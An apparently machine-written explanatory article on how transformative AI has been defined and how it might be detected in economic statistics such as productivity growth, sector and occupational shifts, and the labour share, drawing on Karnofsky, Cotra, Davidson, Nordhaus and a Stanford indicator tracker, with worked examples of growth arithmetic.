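# Defining transformative AI by its economic effects

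## Karnofsky's definition and the economic quantities behind it

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes human society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it this way in a May 2016 blog post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* still makes the same comparison. Karnofsky used very little economics, but later writers have looked for such a change in ordinary economic statistics: faster productivity growth, workers moving between industries and occupations, and income shifting from workers to owners of capital.

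### Two definitions

Karnofsky's post explains why a philanthropic funder should care about AI. Open Philanthropy weighs causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, and in US policy it had looked at changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, Karnofsky used a larger comparison, asking whether it could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought first of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he initially defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either of them.

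He conceded that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a second definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology, which ultimately gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of total world wages, or both.
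- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Only the description about jobs and wages contains an economic quantity. The other two refer back to the historical comparison, so they narrow down how a transition could happen but don't make its size easier to measure.

The jobs-and-wages description is about what AI could do at a competitive price, whether or not anyone uses it. If a law kept such systems out of most workplaces, or firms took fifteen years to reorganise around them, the description would still be true as soon as the systems existed, even if payrolls, wages and output hadn't changed. Karnofsky expected that AI this capable would probably bring a major economic transformation. Economic statistics can be used to test that prediction, but not to test the ability itself, at least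 not directly.

"Most jobs" and "half of wages" are also very different thresholds, because pay is so unequal. UN News' *Pay packet inequality growing worldwide, says new UN report* cites International Labour Organization (ILO) figures showing that about 300 million workers earn around $7,500 a month, while some 1.6 billion, almost half of the world's workers, earn $200. In total, the smaller group earns about seven times as much as the larger one. The ILO's own release, reposted by DevelopmentAid, is headlined *Just 10 percent of workers receive nearly half of global pay* (2019). So AI that could do the work of the best-paid tenth and a few others would meet the wage threshold but not the jobs threshold. AI that could do the work of the poorer half would nearly meet the jobs threshold but would cover perhaps 7 per cent of pay. This comparison is rough, since the ILO counts all workers and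 Karnofsky counts full-time jobs. An AI that works only through a computer would presumably reach the wage threshold first.

Karnofsky fixed the list of tasks at 2016, so later changes in the work people do do not alter which tasks count. If AI took over bookkeeping and the bookkeepers all became nurses, bookkeeping would still count towards the total.

Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that meets the second would quite likely meet the first. AI that could do most 2016 jobs but that nobody deploys would meet the second definition without precipitating a transition. Conversely, AI that can't run a project alone might make human physicists and chemists five times faster, leading to a new energy technology that remakes the world. AI would seem to have precipitated that transition, as the first definition requires. But the case would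 not meet the second definition, because the AI was not "unaided", it could not do most jobs, and the energy technology is not AI-centred.

Neither definition sets a time limit, so a transition could take a decade or a century and still qualify. The twenty years mentioned in the post are part of a forecast, in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within that period at 10 per cent or more.

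Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than related terms such as artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. AI could be transformative through a few domains, such as science, and be poor at the rest. He notes one exception in a footnote, which survives in a forum copy of *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A fully human-level system could still fail to meet the detailed definition if it cost more than the people it might replace. He thought this a minor discrepancy because computing tends to get cheaper.

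### How large a change he meant

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a short follow-up note that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it. They took the term to mean a smaller change, which he blamed partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something far more modest. The same misunderstanding appeared in the academic literature. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) cited consultants' claims that AI is transforming business and comparisons of AI to electricity, and judged that such effects fall far short of Karnofsky's standard.

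To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people not living in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity (a proxy for technological power in general) and the share of people living in a democracy. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, the longer report behind the chart, explains why he chose them. All six are nearly flat for millennia and rise sharply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy may have drifted by about five years over the whole pre-industrial period, then rose by about 36 years. The Black Death, which by his estimate killed nearly a tenth of the world's population, did not lastingly change the course of any of the six. For a modern comparison, he used a universal cure for cancer, which would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and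 would be wonderful, but far from transformative in his sense.

A chart like this can mislead because anything that grows at a steady percentage looks flat and then vertical over a long enough time span. The usual remedy is a logarithmic scale, on which steady growth makes a straight line. Muehlhauser's companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, reports that the jump between 1800 and 1870 still appears on that scale, so the growth rate must have changed.

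But his caveats are substantial. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties. The energy and war-making series cover only the leading Western and Eastern civilisations of each period. He assumed that the industrial revolution caused the bend, and said this was "quite plausibly wrong". Of his measures, only GDP and poverty are economic, which suggests the scale he had in mind was wider than output.

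A footnote in the follow-up note complicates measurement. Open Philanthropy expected a decent chance that AI would more or less lock in an impact of this size within a few decades, but not necessarily that the impact would have arrived by then. Similarly, the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, but most had yet to happen, so statistics from that year would have shown little of them.

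### An economy of one hundred workers

A hypothetical economy can show what the usual statistics measure. It has a hundred workers, who each have one job and work 2,000 hours a year. Over ten years, AI spreads through its offices while prices stay fixed.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Output | $10 million | $13 million |
| Capital (buildings, machines, software) | $30 million | $42 million |
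| Paid to workers | $6 million | $7.15 million |
| Jobs in manufacturing / office services / care | 30 / 40 / 30 | 28 / 30 / 42 |
| Share of output from manufacturing / office services / care | 30% / 50% / 20% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| Clerks / technicians / carers | 40 / 36 / 24 | 15 / 46 / 39 |

Output here means value added, which is what firms sell minus the energy, materials and services they buy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the US government's handbook of statistical methods, explains that value added across all industries sums to GDP.

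Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. In the invented economy it rises from $50 to $65 over ten years, an increase of 30 per cent, or about 2.7 per cent a year. The increase could come from better methods or simply from more equipment, and labour productivity alone does not show which.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to separate the two. It is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and statisticians calculate its growth as what remains after they subtract the growth of the inputs:

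TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Hours have not changed, so the last term is zero. Capital has grown by 40 per cent, about 3.4 per cent a year, and its share of income averages 42.5 per cent over the decade. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1.5 percentage points a year. Take that from 2.7 and TFP growth is about 1.2 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls the 1.5 points capital deepening, meaning more capital behind each hour of work. (In real data a further term allows for changes in the skill and experience of the workforce.)

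TFP is a remainder, so it also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and workers moving to more productive firms. The formula assumes competitive markets in which each input earns what it adds. The official accounts also treat software and computers as capital. If the extra $12 million in the table went on data centres and AI programs, much of AI's contribution would be counted as capital deepening, and TFP could look modest even if AI was causing most of the growth.

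Sector shares show how jobs or output are divided between industries, and a sector's share of jobs can change without a matching change in its share of output. In the table, office services lose a quarter of their workers but still produce half of all output, because output per worker there rises by 73 per cent. Care gains twelve workers. The output shares alone show a small shift of five percentage points from manufacturing to care, but not the job losses in office services.

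The same hundred people can also be grouped by occupation. An industry classification sorts businesses by what they produce, while an occupational one sorts workers by their duties, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Overview of BLS Statistics by Occupation* notes that many occupations appear in a large number of industries. Say that in year 0 the office firms employ 28 of the 40 clerks, and the factories and care homes employ six each. By year 10 the factories have two clerks left, though their total staff has barely changed. Across the whole economy, the clerks' share of jobs falls by 25 points, while no industry's share changes by more than 12. Even the occupational figures understate the change if the remaining technicians now spend their mornings checking AI drafts, because their job title hasn't changed.

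The labour share, which is the fraction of income paid for work, including benefits, falls from 60 to 55 per cent. Workers' pay still rises from $30 to $35.75 an hour, or about 19 per cent, but output per hour rises by 30 per cent and the income of capital owners by 46 per cent. The drop in the labour share is five percentage points, or 8.3 per cent, and the two measures are easy to confuse. The US series in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, for instance, was down 1.6 per cent on the year in the third quarter of 2026, which is slightly less than one percentage point from a level of around 54 per cent.

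The labour share also has weaknesses. A shopkeeper's income is part wage and part return on the shop, and nobody observes the split. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*, the quarterly figures are based on the assumption that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees, which implied a negative return on their capital for 17 quarters in the 1980s. The labour share also doesn't measure inequality among workers, because a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's both count as labour income. If every extra dollar of pay in the table had gone to technicians, the labour share would still be 55 per cent.

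### How growth compounds

Growth at an annual rate g for n years multiplies the starting level by (1 + g)ⁿ. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so output per hour doubles in about 26 years at 2.7 per cent and in about 47 years at 1.5 per cent.

Suppose the invented economy would have grown at 1.5 per cent a year without AI. Economists need an estimate of this no-AI path before they can attribute any growth to AI. On that path, output per hour would have reached $58 in year 10. It is actually $65, which is 12 per cent higher. The gap in year 10 is the same whether the faster growth is temporary or lasting, but its later size depends on which it is. If growth drops back to 1.5 per cent, the gap stays at 12 per cent permanently, which is a one-off rise in the level of productivity. If growth continues at the faster rate, which is a step-up in growth, the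 gap reaches 76 per cent by year 50, and by year 100 output per hour is about three times what it would have been.

The industrial revolution raised economic growth, but annual rates were still surprisingly low. Muehlhauser uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong in which world GDP per person stayed between about $90 and $200 (in 1990 dollars) from ancient times until 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. From a starting point of $200, growth averaged about 0.8 per cent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, 1.6 per cent in the second half and 2.3 per cent in the twentieth century. Growth over the full two centuries averaged less than 1.8 per cent a year, which was enough to multiply income by 33.

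If the invented economy's population is constant, its output per person is growing at 2.7 per cent a year, faster than the world's did in the twentieth century. Yet few people would call its decade a second industrial revolution, since AI has less than doubled its growth rate, from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Growth sped up far more after 1800. Even if output per person had risen from the bottom of DeLong's pre-1800 range to the top within a thousand years, it would have grown by only 0.08 per cent a year, and the average rate after 1800 was more than twenty times that.

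## Turning a historical comparison into measurable criteria

To turn Karnofsky's comparison into a measurable criterion, someone has to decide which feature of the industrial revolution AI must match. Most writers have picked the acceleration of growth, which can be matched either by adding a similar number of percentage points to today's growth rate or by multiplying the rate by a similar factor. The best-known thresholds are based on multiplying. On DeLong's estimates, annual growth in world income per person rose by about 1.7 percentage points after 1800. Adding 1.7 points to the growth rate of today's world economy, which is about 3 per cent, would bring it to less than 5 per cent. Multiplying today's rate by ten, which is closer to what happened to the growth rate after 1800, would bring it to 30 per cent.

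### Thresholds for growth

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the tenfold version in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. By her figures, growth in world output rose from about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to about 1 per cent after 1850. Another tenfold acceleration, from 2 or 3 per cent, would mean growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year. She added that AI counts as transformative if it would cause such growth when used everywhere it would be profitable, so AI that regulators kept out of most workplaces could still qualify.

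Her colleague Tom Davidson used the top of that range in a 2021 report on "explosive growth", which he defined as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. He asked how likely this was by 2100, but his definition has no deadline. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda drafted in 2024 by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists 30 per cent among the markers that others have proposed.

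Output that grows at 30 per cent a year doubles in about 2.6 years and increases nearly fourteenfold in ten. World income per person increased about tenfold over the whole twentieth century.

The 2024 draft has no growth threshold of its own. The same economists' published version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), does have one, according to a summary by the blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger. He says it defines transformative AI as AI that increases TFP growth by at least three to five times historical averages. This probably means that growth must reach three to five times its historical rate, though "increases by" could also mean that the increase alone must be that large.

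This threshold is far lower than Davidson's. Suppose the historical average is 1 per cent a year, so that TFP growth has to reach 3 to 5 per cent. Suppose also that hours worked stay constant, that capital earns 40 per cent of income, and that capital grows as fast as output, as it tends to in the long run. Then output growth equals TFP growth plus 0.4 times output growth, which rearranges to:

output growth = TFP growth ÷ 0.6

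TFP growth of 3 to 5 per cent would then mean output growth of about 5 to 8 per cent. Output growth of 30 per cent would require TFP growth of 18 per cent a year, or eighteen times the average. An economy could pass the TFP test with less than a third of the growth that Davidson had in mind.

### Thresholds for capability

Other writers set the bar by what AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla's working definition of transformative AI is AI that can perform 80 per cent of human tasks across 80 per cent of jobs. If all jobs and tasks had equal weight, that would be at least 64 per cent of all work.

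Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that the share of tasks left to people depends on past automation. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 per cent of the tasks people did in 1800, and people have since taken up new ones. The result therefore depends heavily on which period's tasks are on the list. Ordinary progress could eventually complete a list fixed at some past date without any sudden transition, while a list that keeps adding new human tasks may never be completed. Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages description fixes its list at 2016, so the list doesn't keep growing, but it will look less demanding as time passes.

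Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use a stricter definition in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They define transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people, and that would fully automate labour if implemented. They quote Karnofsky's comparison as another way of putting this, but Karnofsky wanted a term looser than artificial general intelligence, while they set a somewhat higher bar for transformative AI than for general intelligence. They also expect that output growth could then rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 per cent a year. This matches Cotra's range, but it is a prediction about the effect of full automation rather than part of their definition.

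| Source | Quantity | Threshold | Deadline in the definition | Country or world | Capability or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages description | Tasks of 2016 | Most full-time jobs, or over half of wages | None | World | Capability |
| Cotra | Output growth | 20–30% a year | None | World | Outcome, if AI is used wherever profitable |
| Davidson | Output growth | Over 30% a year | None | World | Outcome |
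| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP growth | 3–5 times historical averages | None | Not specified | Outcome |
| Khosla | Tasks within jobs | 80% of tasks in 80% of jobs | None | Not specified | Capability |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Economically valuable tasks | All of them | None | Not specified | Capability |

The geographical column matters because national and world output can grow at very different rates. An oil discovery can raise a small country's output by 30 per cent in a year, but nothing comparable has happened to the world as a whole. AI could transform a few rich economies while world output grew much more slowly because other places had barely adopted it.

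A capability threshold can also be met years before an outcome threshold, or without the outcome threshold ever being met. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a 2025 conference whose contributors had to assume an AI like a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The phrase refers to millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. Even under that assumption, one contributor, Ben Jones, found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation. The three economists who organised the conference are also behind the TFP threshold, so they have defined transformative AI by its effect on productivity and described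 it by its abilities.

### Where the four criteria come from

Economists who doubt that one number can capture a transition can follow several statistics at once. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* had already proposed a pervasive rise in productivity as a key indicator in 2019, without giving a figure. The 2024 draft agenda has a much longer list, with seven groups of indicators that run from computing power and energy use to share prices, interest rates and the terms of trade between countries. Somewhere in it are measures for all four of the criteria that concern productivity, sectors, occupations and the division of income:

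- For productivity, it includes labour productivity and TFP for firms, industries and the whole economy, along with output growth.
- For sectors, it includes shifts in employment between them, and also the appearance of new industries and turnover among companies.
- For occupations, it includes wages in different occupations, jobs created and lost, and the percentage of tasks within each occupation that machines could take over completely.
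- For factor income, it includes the shares of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital.

The list covers occupations least, because it has no direct measure of how the mix of jobs changes. It also sets no thresholds. In a footnote, Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that no single value of any indicator necessarily marks a sharp boundary for transformative AI. They think a body of indicators gives a better sense of the kind and speed of change. They also treat all these measures as partial guides to human welfare, which includes health, happiness and meaning.

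The four criteria therefore group indicators from several authors. Karnofsky did not propose them, and none of the works above presents them as a single test with a ten-year deadline. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, comes closest. In its model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. Given a future path of AI capabilities, the model projects GDP, the labour share, wages, unemployment and the movement of workers, which are mostly the same indicators. But it runs only from 2026 to 2030, and it produces three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) without setting a threshold that would count as meeting a test. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

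### The ten-year window

Karnofsky set no time limit for the transition, but later writers have added speed to his definition. The 2024 draft attributes to him a transition much faster than the earlier revolutions, though his wording does not include this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that Brynjolfsson's research group updates monthly, is likewise meant to detect a change at least as large as the industrial revolution but much faster.

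A public statement that Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised in July 2026 does mention ten years. Sixteen Nobel laureates joined it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reproduces the full text, which warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could drive a transformation larger than the industrial revolution. The ten years apply to AI's power. The signatories expect the economic change to be fast by historical standards but don't say when it should show up in statistics.

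Brynjolfsson has a ten-year bet on productivity growth with the economist Robert Gordon. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a friend and co-author of Brynjolfsson's, gives the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private nonfarm business averages over 1.8 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The window and threshold are clear, but growth at that rate would raise output per hour by only about 20 per cent in a decade, so Brynjolfsson could win comfortably without anything like an industrial revolution.

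The ten-year window is a later addition, so it needs its own justification. Ten years is long enough to smooth out most recessions and short enough to be useful to people making decisions now. The window also makes the test stricter than Karnofsky's, because a transition that took forty years would satisfy his definition but could fail this one.

The starting date matters too. The period could begin when a sufficiently capable system exists, when firms begin to use it widely, or when the statistics first depart from their previous trend. Suppose productivity grows at 1.5 per cent a year for seven years while firms reorganise, and then at 5 per cent for three. The average for the decade is about 2.5 per cent, which looks like a mild improvement, although the annual growth rate has more than tripled by the end. A decade that began in year seven might give a very different result.

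### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The closest earlier model for a set of criteria is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate. He first circulated it as a working paper in 2015 and published the final version in a journal in 2021. He defines a singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth rise sharply and keep rising. In a January 2017 revision, he sets the threshold at economic growth above 20 per cent a year (Nordhaus, 2017).

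His tests come out of a growth model, so each has a reason behind it. The model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and the like), and everything depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, meaning how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative price changes. Output growth follows this formula:

output growth = a × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − a) × growth of L

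K is the quantity of capital, A is how productive each unit of it is, L is labour, and a is capital's share of income. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, firms keep switching to capital as it improves, and a rises towards one. Output then becomes proportional to A × K. Because people save and invest a fixed fraction of output, capital grows at a rate proportional to output divided by K, which is now proportional to A. If A improves by 10 per cent a year, the growth rate of capital itself rises by 10 per cent a year, and output growth increases without limit.

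If the elasticity is below one, capital's share instead shrinks towards zero, labour becomes the bottleneck, and growth in output per person eventually stops no matter how good the computers get.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, 10 per cent annual improvement in capital and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Labour's share of income collapsed as nearly all income went to capital, but wage growth still accelerated, reaching 200 per cent a year in year 80.

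He then looked for early signs of this process in US data:

| What should happen before a singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods whose prices fall fastest | 89 categories of consumption, 1929–2012 | Negative: the share fell slightly |
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous: close to one |
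| Productivity growth rises | TFP by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income rises | National income, 1948–2015 | Positive: up nearly half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Private capital and business output since 1960 | Negative: the overall ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Positive, but slow |
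| TFP accelerates in industries outside information technology | Industry TFP up to 2014 | Negative: no broad acceleration |

The last row relates to a claim by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics were missing a boom in digital productivity. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians were underestimating improvements in computers and software, the industries that bought them would seem to get more output from the same measured inputs. Their TFP should therefore have surged, but it did not.

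Secondary accounts disagree about the number of tests. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* lists six, while Futurism and a forum thread, *link post are we approaching the singularity*, list seven. The 2017 revision partly explains the difference. Nordhaus announces five supply-side tests, adds one on mismeasurement, and lists six in his summary table. The consumption test in the first row of the table above comes earlier in the paper, and counting it makes seven. He leaves it out of the summary, perhaps because his theory implies that consumer demand alone could speed up growth but never produce a singularity. Futurism also mentions falling prices of capital goods, which is not a separate test in the 2017 revision and may come from the 2015 version.

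Two of the six supply-side tests were positive, and Nordhaus asked how long those trends would take to matter. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. At the recent pace, capital's share of US income would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent of the capital stock, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

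This is good evidence that no singularity was visible in 2015, but weaker evidence about when one might occur. A straight-line projection is a poor guide to a process that accelerates, and Nordhaus calls the exercise primitive. His simulated economy takes decades to look unusual, so an economy early on that path could easily fail the productivity test. The data also end before modern language models existed.

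His set is also incomplete as a model for the four criteria. It covers productivity and factor income well and touches on sectors through consumer spending, but it has no test of occupations.

### Choices that any test has to make

Nordhaus had seven results and no rule for combining them, beyond noting that most were unfavourable. Anyone who uses several criteria has to decide whether AI must meet all of them or just one. If four independent indicators each had a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm 59 per cent of the time, while all four would do so together about once in 600 cases. But requiring all four could exclude AI that has a large economic effect. For example, AI that made every industry equally more productive could multiply output without changing the mix of industries, and would fail if one of the criteria were a change in that mix.

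The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, which was inspired by Nordhaus, keeps his tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share, but drops his other three supply-side tests. Estimates of the elasticity are hard to keep up to date, and productivity gains that official accounts miss are hard to track by definition. The ratio of capital to output has a more basic problem because automation could move it in either direction. Capital might accumulate before automation raises output much, but eventually each unit of capital should produce more, which would lower the ratio. With additions such as interest rates and electricity generation, the tracker has twelve indicators, none of which measures employment by sector or occupation.

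On 1 July 2026, two of the twelve indicators showed "strong" evidence of transformation, four "mild" and six "neutral". These results would count as a transformation under way if any one indicator were enough, but not if all twelve had to agree. The Lab itself judged that there was no decisive evidence. The three neutral results for growth in output, TFP and labour productivity seem the most informative, because the other indicators are supposed to be early signs of faster growth.

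A test must also specify whether it measures the level of productivity or its growth rate. For example, a level test might require output per hour to be about 50 per cent above the no-AI path after ten years. If that path grows at 1.5 per cent a year, steady growth of 5.7 per cent would meet the requirement. Five years at 10 per cent followed by five at 1.5 per cent would very nearly meet it too. In the second case, a test of the growth rate at the end of the decade would show no effect, because growth would have returned to normal, even though output per hour would still be about 50 per cent higher than it would have been without AI.

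A growth-rate test also needs a minimum duration, because output can jump for a year as an economy recovers from a war or a deep recession. None of the published thresholds specifies how many years of fast growth would count. The Stanford tracker averages each indicator over one year, which removes seasonal noise but not the effects of a business cycle. Requiring five years would be safer, though in a ten-year window the acceleration would then have to begin by year five.

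Karnofsky's definition requires that AI "precipitates" the change, so it isn't enough for growth to speed up while AI is spreading. Measuring AI's effect therefore depends on an assumption about growth without AI, which nobody can observe. In the invented economy of one hundred workers, the 12 per cent gain in output per hour was calculated by assuming growth of 1.5 per cent a year without AI. If the economy would have grown at 2.2 per cent anyway, for example because of better schooling, AI's effect shrinks to less than 5 per cent, even though the recorded figures are the same. Nordhaus likewise thought his productivity test was central but not very good at identifying a cause, since productivity growth can rise for other reasons.

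To set the tracker's baseline, the researchers fit a trend to each indicator using data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and simulate thousands of ways it might have continued by chance. A result in the top fifth of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth as strong. But they centre the simulations on the trend's value in 2010 and hold it flat from there, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before can still count as evidence. Both "strong" results, for the capital share and for software and research as a share of business assets, continue old upward trends. Nordhaus had already found the capital share rising before 2015. The Lab chose this baseline because it thought a persistent trend might be part of the transformation, but the choice means that a strong result can't be credited to recent AI. In an earlier version of the tracker, the Lab warned that the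 indicators were consistent with explosive growth but didn't necessarily prove it was coming.

Other methods compare industries or firms that use AI heavily with those that don't, but they miss effects that spread to everyone, such as lower prices for non-users. Others add up measured savings on individual tasks, which leaves out the effects of new products and reorganised firms.

Lower thresholds require a more precise estimate of growth without AI. World output could not plausibly grow by 30 per cent a year without AI, so a rough estimate would be enough to rule out most other explanations for Davidson's explosive growth. If the threshold is three times the usual TFP growth, the choice of baseline period matters, because US productivity grew much faster in the 1950s than after 1970. Brynjolfsson will win his bet if US productivity growth averages 1.9 per cent over the decade, but changing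 the estimate of growth without AI by a tenth of a percentage point could change whether the win is attributed to AI.

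## A step-up in productivity growth

Brynjolfsson and colleagues set the bar for transformative AI at three to five times the historical rate of TFP growth. For the United States, a reasonable starting figure is 1.1 per cent a year. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, take this figure from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which projects that TFP in nonfarm business will grow at that average rate over the next thirty years. It is close to the 1.0 per cent that Nordhaus found for 2000–14. The CBO's projection includes 0.1 percentage points a year from AI over the coming decade, so it isn't quite a no-AI baseline.

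| TFP growth a year | Rise in ten years | Level compared with the 1.1% path |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (CBO projection) | 12% | – |
| 1.6% | 17% | 5% higher |
| 2.1% | 23% | 10% higher |
| 3.3% (three times) | 38% | 24% higher |
| 5.5% (five times) | 71% | 53% higher |

The rates of 1.6 and 2.1 per cent come from scenarios that Dynan and colleagues use to study the federal budget. In the harsher one, AI adds a full percentage point to TFP growth and permanently pushes 6 per cent of workers out of the workforce, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Even with this severe upheaval, TFP growth would fall just short of doubling.

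To reach the threefold threshold, AI has to add 2.2 percentage points a year for a decade. The resulting gap is 24 per cent, or about 22 log points. (A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm. It is close to 1 per cent when changes are small, and successive changes in log points can be added.) If capital earned 40 per cent of income and grew as fast as output, output per hour would have to grow faster still, at about 5.5 per cent a year.

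Davidson's figure of 30 per cent a year is far higher, and would multiply output almost fourteenfold in ten years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris on a century of ordinary growth, at 3.5 per cent a year, which would make the world economy about thirty times larger. Morris thinks there aren't enough resources to produce thirty times as much of what people produce now, so the economy would have to change profoundly. At 30 per cent a year, the same expansion would take thirteen years.

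### Why ten years may not settle it

Two economies could both have TFP growth of 3.3 per cent a year for ten years and then diverge. In the first, AI has by then taken over all the work it ever will, and growth drops back to 1.1 per cent. In the second, AI keeps speeding up invention and growth stays at 3.3 per cent. By year 20, TFP is 54 per cent above its starting level in the first economy and 91 per cent above it in the second. Their statistics for the first decade would be identical, so they could not show which economy had experienced a step-up in growth and which a one-off rise in level, unless the boost ended before the decade did.

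The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects a one-off rise in productivity that would look like an acceleration for some years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a compendium of such predictions, reports that the group expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades. An economist with data only up to 2032 might extrapolate from that peak and overestimate the later gains.

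The usual argument for a lasting step-up is that AI speeds up innovation by making researchers more productive, as well as raising everyone else's productivity. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek combined the two effects in a 2023 projection. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that cognitive work makes up about 60 per cent of the economy, which gives a one-off gain of 18 per cent over ten years. They also assumed that faster innovation adds one percentage point a year to baseline growth of 1.5 per cent a year. With both effects, output nearly doubles in twenty years.

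After the first ten years, productivity on that path would be about 51 per cent above its starting level. But a one-off gain of 30 per cent on top of unchanged underlying growth would give the same total. Telling the two apart would require other evidence, such as whether laboratories were producing more useful inventions.

Ordinary fluctuations in growth make a step-up harder to detect. Suppose that annual TFP growth varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The average over ten years would then have a standard error of about 0.5 points. A boost of 2.2 points would stand out clearly, but a boost of 0.5 points would take about 36 years to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. If one compared the first five years of the decade with the last five to see whether a boost had faded, only a change of about 1.9 points or more would reach that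 threshold. Detection is probably harder in real data because a recession or a boom affects several neighbouring years.

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, uses the same year-to-year variation to question whether accelerations in growth should be compared as multiples. Growth in UK output per person averaged 0.07 per cent a year between 1252 and 1652 and 1.02 per cent between 1850 and 1913, roughly a fifteenfold acceleration. But growth before the industrial revolution was so erratic that single years at ten times the average were fairly common, and such years are much rarer now. Clancy therefore measures the acceleration in standard deviations of annual growth, and finds that an equivalent acceleration today would bring growth in the most advanced economies to about 2.8 per cent a year.

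On that scale, AI could match the industrial revolution's acceleration and still fall far short of the threefold TFP threshold. The scale isn't obviously the right one, though. Harvest failures and patchy records presumably explain much of the old volatility, and it's hard to see why a run of bad harvests should make the later acceleration count for less.

### Adding up savings task by task

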